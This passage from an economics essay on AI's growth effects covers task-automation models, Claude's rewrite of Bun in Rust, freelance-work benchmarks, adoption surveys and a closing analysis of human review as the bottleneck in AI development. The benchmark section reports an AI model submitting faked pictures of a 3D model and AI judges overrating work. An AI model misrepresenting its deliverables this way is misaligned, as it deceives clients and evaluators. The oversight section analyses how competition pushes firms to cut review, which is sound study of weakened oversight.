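The formula also treats the people who used to do the automated work as idle. If they and their equipment were just as productive in the remaining tasks, automating cognitive work would give those tasks 50% more inputs. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 78% instead of 19%. Not every accountant can become a good electrician, so the true gain is probably between those two figures. For software, the same adjustment raises the gain from 2% to 4% when σ is 0.5.

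Losing software reduces output much more than adding software raises it. With σ at 0.5, an economy that lost 90% of its software would lose about 15% of its output, and one that lost 99% would lose two thirds. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. For example, someone could use an AI system skilled at software engineering to hack the financial system.

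Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which suggests that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They treat these values as an upper limit on σ because the studies include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers' share of US business income, which has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, even though computing power has grown enormously.

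The fall in that share fits a σ below 1, but it is surprisingly small. If σ were 0.5 and firms had found no new uses for computers, a hundredfold rise in computing power relative to output would have cut the share to a hundredth of its old level. The share fell by less than a third, presumably because firms kept giving computers new tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine's cost falls by 3.6% a year relative to the person's, after 20 years the task costs about half as much as it would with a person.

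To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks, f, that machines had done in each decade since 1950. They used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 important tasks that firms did in 1950 and still do today, all of which people could in principle perform. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task by each date. For US private business, f rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

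Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official statistics and one further assumption, that the tasks firms automate next use more labour than the average remaining task. They justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. On this basis, the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, so total factor productivity growth was

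−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year,

where −0.1 covers people's own improvement and everything else.

They then calculated that at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The third of tasks that machines already did would have become extremely cheap and made up a shrinking share of total cost. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been close to zero instead of 42%, so further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. If AI follows the same pattern, getting better at tasks it already does will add much less to growth than learning new ones.

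The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. With σ at 0.1, it falls to 57%. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as Deep Research estimated, their lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving automation with almost no role. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the estimates vary. This will reveal random errors, but if the tool makes the same mistake every time, only independent evidence on when firms automated particular tasks would expose it. The estimate has also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

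### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function and set r, the returns to research, to one third, close to the estimate for the US economy. In the model, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it with two rates of improvement.

The first simulation assumes that AI continues past patterns and that machines keep the 3.6-point lead seen in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's essay.

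In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' productivity has grown 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth is above 6% a year by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. If the economy began to behave like the computer industry only later, it would presumably reach each stage later too.

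These figures come from the March 2026 version. In slides from May, Jones raised the growth rate for 2040 in the second simulation from 9.6% to 13%, while the first simulation hardly changed. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a later version of the paper uses a σ of 0.2. Using that value in the March calculations would put the growth lost by freezing automation between 57% and 87%.

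The most important number in both simulations is the automation rate, v, which is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at about

h + v/(1 − σ),

where h is the yearly improvement in people's own work and in productivity generally. With σ at 0.3, halving the number of human tasks could raise output 2.7-fold, because people can concentrate on those that remain. The table shows the growth that different automation rates support when σ is 0.3 and h is zero.

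| Automation rate, v | Years until half as many human tasks remain | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 41 | 2.4% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 7 | 14% |
| 21% | 3 | 30% |

The automation rate also determines whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti show that it does if the growth rate from the formula exceeds the economy's initial total growth rate, which they put at 3%. With h set at 0.5%, as they assume, the formula gives 0.5 + 1.7/0.7, or about 2.9%, for private business, which is just below the threshold, and about 6.2% for computers, which is about twice it.

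Private business would cross the threshold if its automation rate were 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Even below the threshold, growth in the first simulation would eventually approach 19% a year if the share of tasks left to people kept shrinking towards zero, but the transition would take far longer than a century. If people always had to do 3% of the tasks, growth would instead eventually fall to 0.5% a year. Yet these two futures, and a third in which machines eventually do everything, look practically the same for the next 75 years.

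### Objections and replies

The model has a fixed set of tasks, but real firms often drop a task or invent a new one. Jones and Tonetti reply that a new way of doing an old task has the same effect as a better machine. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They add that when every task is essential, a new task may reduce output because it could be another weak link. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

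This deals with new methods better than with production that firms rearrange around a bottleneck. Suppose no robot can rewire an old house, but builders can put up a new one from factory-made walls with the wiring already inside. They have avoided the task "rewire an old house" but automated the task "provide a house with safe wiring", so whether we count this as automation depends on how broadly we define a task. We also can't tell from Deep Research's lists how often firms avoid a bottleneck, because the lists include only tasks that firms did in 1950 and still do.

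In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that innovation in the model is undirected. Each new idea makes machines better at every task by the same proportion, but real companies have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this objection some theoretical support. In its model, machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are complements, firms put more of their capital into the tasks with the least data. Automation then keeps spreading and outweighs the Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving activities take up a growing share of spending and hold back growth. But firms also had reasons to work on bottlenecks in the past, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. The objection therefore implies faster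 growth than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than before.

Bayesian Investor thinks it will, because earlier machines each did one thing, whereas current AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, and how well machines can substitute for people would no longer matter. In terms of the table, if people still did essential work, 30% growth would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the historical rate.

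Jones and Tonetti's answer is the second simulation. They regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot car race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

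These examples show that automating a whole job can take much longer than automating its most visible task. They are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many tasks at once, since both began with systems built for one purpose. The computer industry is the fastest case in Jones and Tonetti's data, but those data don't establish it as an upper limit. However, the forecast of general-purpose robots by 2030 rests mostly on extending progress in software to physical work. Bayesian Investor cites demonstrations of dexterous robots, but these don't show that robots can do most manual jobs cheaply.

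### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. An invented example shows why. An economy has 100 workers and AI systems equivalent to another 100. Its effective labour follows the same formula as research effort in Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.5. The AI workforce grows tenfold each round. In one case AI always does half of the tasks, while in the other the share left to people halves each round.

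| Round | AI workforce | Effective labour if AI always does half of the tasks | Effective labour if the share left to people halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 364 | 842 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 396 | 4,295 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 400 | 20,898 |

In the first case, effective labour can never exceed 400, however many AI workers there are. In the second, the ceiling quadruples every time the share left to people halves, and effective labour soon grows about as fast as the ceiling. Growth becomes explosive if the larger AI workforce also speeds up the research needed to automate the next tasks, which shortens each round.

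The two models lead to different conclusions, but both include feedback from automation to research, and in both, essential human tasks can hold growth back. They differ on how strongly better AI speeds up further automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better AI speeds it up by raising the output of the whole economy, part of which pays for research of every kind. Coey points out that this leaves out the possibility that AI improves AI in particular. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, AI workers improve software and chips directly, so the AI workforce can grow much faster than the economy.

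A larger AI workforce does not guarantee that automation spreads to ordinary jobs, though. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI systems on research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that most economically valuable work requires. AI could keep getting better at narrow tasks while its broad abilities improve slowly. In the extreme case where all progress stayed within the software industry, the gain would be limited to the few per cent in the infinite-software calculation.

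### Measuring the automation rate

One way to test the two views is to see whether the automation rate rises as AI improves. Jones and Tonetti found that the rate had fallen slightly in private business since 2000 but had risen substantially in the software industry. If the economy-wide rate stays near 2% into the 2030s while AI models keep getting better, the forecast of slow growth will look right. A steady 4% would fit their computer-industry simulation. If the rate passes 10% and keeps climbing, automation is overcoming the weak links.

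A measure of how quickly machines take over work has to cover all kinds of work and count what machines actually do, and AI benchmarks do neither. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research come only from tests of well-specified computer tasks. They imply that AI learns to do more than 90% of the remaining work each year, over 50 times the rate in private business.

Some individual tasks could provide an earlier test. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing several for at least a few more decades, including caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. If robots are routinely rewiring buildings by then, the past rate of automation is a poor guide to the future rate.

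It will take longer to tell the views apart using growth statistics, because an increase in growth from 2.0% to 2.2% would be hard to detect amid ordinary fluctuations. By 2040, however, the growth forecasts range from a little over 2% to at least 30%. Capital's share of income is another possible sign, since it would approach 100% if machines took over every task. But that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 while the automation rate fell slightly, so a further rise would be weak evidence unless the automation rate rose too.

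## Which complements can AI systems build, and which wait for people?

AI systems can now build some of their own complements in days, especially software that a computer can test. They also complete about 40% of a sample of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Progress is much slower when a laboratory has to test the result, or when managers, customers and regulators have to agree to a change. About a quarter of American firms use AI, most of them for only a few purposes, and the effect on national productivity is still small.

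### Software that a computer can test

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. Its programmers first wrote it in Zig, a language in which they had to manage memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days while he supervised. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, estimates that a small team would have needed a year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features.

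He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Then 64 copies of Claude worked on the files at once. At least two other copies reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but the code did not yet compile into a working program. Claude fixed the roughly 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours, and then had to make the program pass Bun's tests.

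Claude Code has run on the rewritten version since June 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Using the AI for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has done something similar. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In both projects, the engineers themselves estimated how long people would have taken, and Sumner's employer sells the AI he used. Even if the true savings were half as large, both projects would be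 far faster than ordinary rewrites.

The speed came largely from automatic checks. Bun's test suite contains about a million assertions, each comparing what the program does with what it should do. The tests are written in a third language, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. If a person had instead had to read the million new lines at 500 lines an hour, it would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and the rewrite would have been no faster than without AI. Automatic checks also make it easier to use many agents at once, because each agent can quickly find out whether its change works. And a failed test harms nobody, so it is acceptable for the agents to make thousands of mistakes.

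A rewrite is close to the ideal case, because the old program already defines the right result. No existing test can show whether a hospital's first AI scheduling system suits its nurses. The Bun project also needed someone who knew the code. Sumner had written the first version, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems. When copies of Claude began to undo each other's work, he had to change their instructions.

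### Paid professional work

Most professional work has no test suite, so people have to judge whether it is good enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

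When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise may come from how people ran the models. In the July test, a second AI agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Firms can use the same methods, so these gains are still useful in practice.

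The July test also showed how hard the work is to check. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, tried using AI judges instead of people. The judges had been calibrated on older models, and they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakes only by opening the 3D model. AI can therefore produce professional work faster than it can reliably judge it, and someone with the right skills still has to check the result.

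The 41% automation rate applies to a sample of freelance projects, not to all professional work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labour or contact with other people, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. Building a complement often involves all three. Freelance projects also come with a complete brief, whereas employees often have to find out what their firm needs.

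Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work, using tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best models scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. Hong then tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Work that meets two thirds of the requirements can still save time, but a colleague has to find and fix the faults.

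### Products that need a physical test

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, which is usually a job for specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests that found evidence of binding across five targets. Binding means attaching to a chosen molecule, as many drugs must. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to the news site UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

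If each design independently has an 11% chance of success, a laboratory has to test 20 for a 90% chance that at least one works. If better AI raised the success rate to 50%, four designs would be enough. The laboratory would save materials and staff time but little waiting time, since it can test 20 designs at once. Suppose designing a batch of proteins used to take three weeks and testing it takes another three. Even if AI designs the batch instantly, each round still takes three weeks, half as long as before.

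Binding is also only the first test. To become a drug, a protein must reach the right part of the body, do no serious harm and help patients. Trials in people take years, partly because some effects appear slowly. AI could remove some rounds of testing by predicting the results accurately enough, but researchers would need laboratory data to know when to trust the predictions, and regulators would need to accept them as evidence.

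### Organisations, skills and rules

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that the benefits of AI agents will lag behind their abilities, "perhaps by many years". His paper, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), is a comment on an essay by Hadfield and Koh about an economy of AI agents. A worker can try out a chatbot alone. An agent that bargains with suppliers or monitors staff, however, is of little use unless the firm and its partners change things that are meant to be hard to change, such as contracts, management habits, licensing rules and laws. Bryan lists five requirements for putting an agent to work, from easiest to hardest:

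1. Explain the task to the agent.
2. Make sure that it tries to do the task.
3. Make sure that its approach still works once other people and agents respond to it.
4. Get it the information and help it needs from others.
5. Persuade partners, customers and regulators to let it act.

He regards only the first two as mainly technical. An agent that buys parts for a carmaker, for example, has to know what the rest of the company is planning, but employees whose careers depend on its choice may hide or slant what they tell it. It could write a 20,000-page contract covering every eventuality, but nobody could read it, and it is unclear whether a person who signed it should be liable. A more capable agent would write a better contract, but that would not settle the question of liability.

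Bryan compares agents with the motor vehicle. In 1885 a farmer might have expected cars to make the trip to market easier. The larger benefit came from the tractor, which needed new ploughs, adjustable wheels, local dealers and mechanics, as well as bigger farms with silos and railway connections for the extra grain. Bryan argues from history and does not estimate how long the delay will be this time. An AI agent could design the plough much faster than engineers did, but it could not make neighbouring farmers sell the land needed for bigger farms.

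**Human bottlenecks.** Inventing a product also involves many people, even when AI has most of the ideas. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, examine limits on innovation that come from how people think and deal with one another. They call these human bottlenecks, and find that AI relieves some and makes others worse:

- **Having ideas.** AI produces ideas quickly, but they tend to resemble one another because the models learn from much the same data. Telling a model to make its ideas bolder and more distinct increases their variety. The same instruction has almost no effect on people.
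- **Choosing among them.** More ideas mean more work for the people who screen them, and tired evaluators tend to reject what is unfamiliar. Fluent writing also makes weak ideas look better than they are.
- **Learning what customers want.** AI can simulate customers, but simulations often miss irrational habits, such as sticking with a bad purchase because it was expensive. People also struggle to describe what they want from a kind of product they have never seen.
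- **Getting people to adopt the product.** Customers influence each other, so small errors in simulating each person add up. De Freitas and colleagues know of no current AI solution.

Solving one problem can move the bottleneck elsewhere. Junior employees may tell a chatbot ideas they wouldn't risk mentioning in a meeting. But if their managers then discuss those ideas in the usual way, rank still influences which ones are chosen. Fixing this requires changing how the meeting works, for example by removing names from the proposals. A better model can't make that change unless the managers agree.

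De Freitas and colleagues expect some bottlenecks to shrink as AI improves and others to last. They count AI's lack of lived experience among the lasting ones. Some of the most original products come from users with extreme needs who built their own solutions, and much of what these users know is hard to put into words. This is a good reason to doubt that AI trained on text can replace them, but it doesn't prove that it can't. AI that learns from video, or from observing how people use a product, might pick up some of this knowledge.

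In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, because different things limit the speed of each. One of their examples is a system that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Users often discover such failures only in practice, so they have to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can kill.

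Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a "normal" technology is about the speed of change, not about how capable AI can become. They could therefore accept every AI benchmark result and still expect a slow transformation. Their forecast would be wrong if developers learned to test AI thoroughly without real patients or customers, or if most firms could benefit from AI without changing much.

**Skills.** In one respect, people need less training to use AI than they needed for earlier technologies. Machine learning once required specialists and special data for each use, but anyone who can write a request can use a chatbot. Bryan gives this as one reason chatbots spread so fast. Users still have to recognise a bad answer, though. Sumner could do this for Bun because he had spent years working on it. A manager who gives AI a job that nobody at the firm understands will find it harder. People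 usually learn to judge such work by doing it themselves, and AI now does that work.

### Fitting into old firms or starting new ones

These arguments compare AI with machines, such as motors, that could not adapt to their surroundings. An AI agent can read a firm's documents, use its existing software and answer its email, so the firm can give it a task without changing the jobs that come before and after that task. AI agents might therefore spread with as little disruption as lasers did.

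An AI agent added to an unchanged process may bring only part of the benefit, as electric motors did when factories used them to turn the old shafts. Suppose an employee takes a day to write a proposal and then waits five days for approval. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the proposal is ready about 15% sooner. To save more time, the firm has to change who approves proposals and how, and the current approvers may object.

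New firms have no old procedures to protect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. Similarly, American data show that firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to 19, though some of the smallest firms are old.

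New firms take time to replace old ones, however. If firms built around AI start with 1% of a market and grow by 50% a year while the market stays the same size, they need almost ten years to reach half of it. If they double every year, they need less than six. Growing this fast is easier in online services than in health care, where a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients who trust it. New firms avoid the habits of old ones, but the same courts, regulators and customers decide what their agents may do.

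### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. The share reporting AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals, which finds much more widespread AI use at work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives larger firms more weight. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be typical.

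| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
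| Firms in four countries whose executives say they use AI | Published in early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Most of these figures can be right at once. If one firm with 90 employees uses AI and nine firms with a total of ten employees do not, 10% of firms use AI, but 90% of employees work for a firm that does. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026.

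The measured rate of AI use also depends on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes. Once it asked about any business function, the figure was around 30%. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The overall share stayed at about 25%, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the answers.

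AI use varies widely by industry. In May 2026, it was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance, compared with 19.8% nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Within health care, nursing homes and similar facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and clinics. These differences are what one would expect if AI helps most with work done on a computer.

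Most adopters use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it made them twice as fast during those hours, they would get about 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

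At the pace of the past year, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Electric motors spread much more slowly, taking about 26 years to reach a quarter of factory power, but the two figures measure different things. The motor figure is the share of the work that motors did, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if it has used AI at least once in a two-week period. Nobody has an equally good measure of AI's share of the economy's work.

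### Productivity and output

Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that US executives were more optimistic and already reported positive effects. The measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. These gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs, which suggests that some firms are already using AI to invent.

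The productivity J-curve predicts small gains in the early years, when firms pay for changes that bring returns only later. But we would also see small gains if AI did little for most firms. Distinguishing between these explanations requires following the same firms over time.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) examines AI adoption using Census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI for production became less productive and less profitable at first, but those that had adopted it before 2017 and survived later grew faster. The losses fell mainly on older firms. About a third of the loss at older factories came from giving up established management practices, such as setting targets and tracking results. This is the best firm-level evidence for a J-curve, and it supports the view that new firms can adapt more easily. But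 it concerns AI built into production before ChatGPT existed. A marketing department that adopts a chatbot has much less to reorganise, so it may see neither the early loss nor the later gain.

In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports a Stanford scholar's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because the whole economy is entering the later "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), they conclude that the recent increase mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

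For 2025, the Federal Reserve economists have the stronger case. Firms that use AI for an hour or two a week can hardly have doubled the nation's productivity growth, and most have yet to attempt the costly reorganisation that precedes large gains. However, the economists did most of their analysis in June 2026, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms performed better the more widely they used AI. This could mean broad use improves performance, or that well-run firms adopt more technology of every kind.

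AI has so far affected output more through spending than through productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the boom in data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards GDP. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the rise in the stock market, which leads people to spend more.

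These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large". They do show how much infrastructure AI needs. The United States now spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them. Carollo and colleagues note that this demand has driven up the price of memory chips. AI can help design chips and data centres, but companies still have to make the chips, build the data centres and connect them to power.

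Reorganising around the electric motor meant building new factories. Furman's data also show no sign yet that firms are rebuilding their workplaces around AI. Over the past year, US spending on factory construction fell by 22% after adjusting for costs, and spending on offices by 13%. High interest rates may explain part of this, and firms may need new software and procedures for AI more than new buildings.

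### Who invents each complement and who approves it

The table extends the earlier list of complements from the electric motor to AI. The second column covers inventing each complement, and the third covers the steps that can still take a long time after it is invented.

| Complement | Who can invent it now | Who must test or approve it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with existing tests | AI, with an engineer supervising | Mostly automatic tests | Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days |
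| Professional work such as designs and reports | AI for some projects, people for the rest | Clients and skilled reviewers | AI completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Physical products | AI and scientists together | Laboratories, then often regulators | About 11% of OpenAI's protein designs bound their targets, and drug trials would still take years |
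| Reorganisation of work | AI can draft plans, but staff know the details | Managers, staff and business partners | 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer functions |
| Skills | Workers and employers, with some help from AI | Employers and customers | Chatbots need little training, but judging their work takes experience |
| Data centres and power supply | Engineers, with growing help from AI | Chip makers, builders, utilities and governments | The US spends about $840 billion a year, and memory chips have become more expensive |
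| Laws, contracts and liability | Lawyers and officials, with AI able to write drafts | Legislatures, courts and regulators | Bryan's historical parallels suggest long delays, but nobody has measured them for AI agents |

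## What happens to human oversight when people are the slowest step?

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what AI systems do, including their research. Faster AI research does not make people read or think faster, so human review acts like the essential tasks that cap research effort in Tadepalli's model. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, review takes up a larger share of the schedule, and developers gain more by cutting it.

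### A ten-day review in a 100-day cycle

Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop each new version of its AI model. People spend 10 of those days reviewing the important changes, studying the test results and deciding whether the new version is safe to use. The other 90 days go to writing code, running experiments and training. If AI does this work 20 times as fast, it takes 4.5 days. The whole cycle then takes 14.5 days, and human review takes up 69% of it.

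| Speed of all other work | Length of cycle | Share spent on review | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 days | 10% | – |
| 2 times as fast | 55 days | 18% | 1.8 times |
| 20 times as fast | 14.5 days | 69% | 6.9 times |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 days | 92% | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 10 days | 100% | 10 times |

Further speedups cannot raise the total gain above tenfold. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that leading companies are still closer to the second row than to the third.

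The company could move some of its researchers into review. If half the review can be divided among more people, doubling the number of reviewers cuts it from ten days to 7.5, but no number of reviewers can cut it below five. Review could also take longer because AI produces more to check. If each cycle brings twice as much material, the original team needs 20 days, and the overall gain falls from 6.9 to 4.1 times.

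The same problem arises outside AI companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Some delays come from fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice before its advisory committees meet. If research ran ten times as fast, scientists would do in those 15 days what now takes them 150.

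### Three responses and the pressure of competition

A company whose reviewers can't keep up can review less, use AI reviewers, or accept the slower pace. The next table compares these choices using invented numbers. Each cycle introduces one serious fault, and a full human review catches 90% of such faults. A human review a fifth as long catches a fifth as many. AI review takes half a day and catches 60%.

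| Response | Length of cycle | Cycles a year | Serious faults missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 days | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Accept the slower pace | 14.5 days | 25 | 2.5 |
| Cut human review to two days | 6.5 days | 56 | 46 |
| Let AI do all the reviewing | 5 days | 73 | 29 |

Even the company that keeps its full human review misses about seven times as many faults a year as before, because it runs seven times as many cycles. To keep missed faults at 0.4 a year, its reviewers would have to catch about 98.5% of faults instead of 90%.

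Automation also makes it more tempting to cut review. Cutting eight days of review used to shorten the cycle by 8%, but with automation it shortens the cycle by 55%. If each cycle makes the model 2% better, after a year a company that keeps the full review has a model 1.6 times as good as the one it started with, while a rival with a two-day review has one three times as good.

The rival also doesn't bear all the harm from the faults it misses. Firms therefore do too little review, much as firms in the classic models do too little research because others get part of the benefit. Suppose a company that cuts review takes 3 units of profit from its rival, and the extra risk costs each of them 2. Each company then gains 1 by cutting review, whatever its rival does. If both cut review, the transfers cancel and each loses 4.

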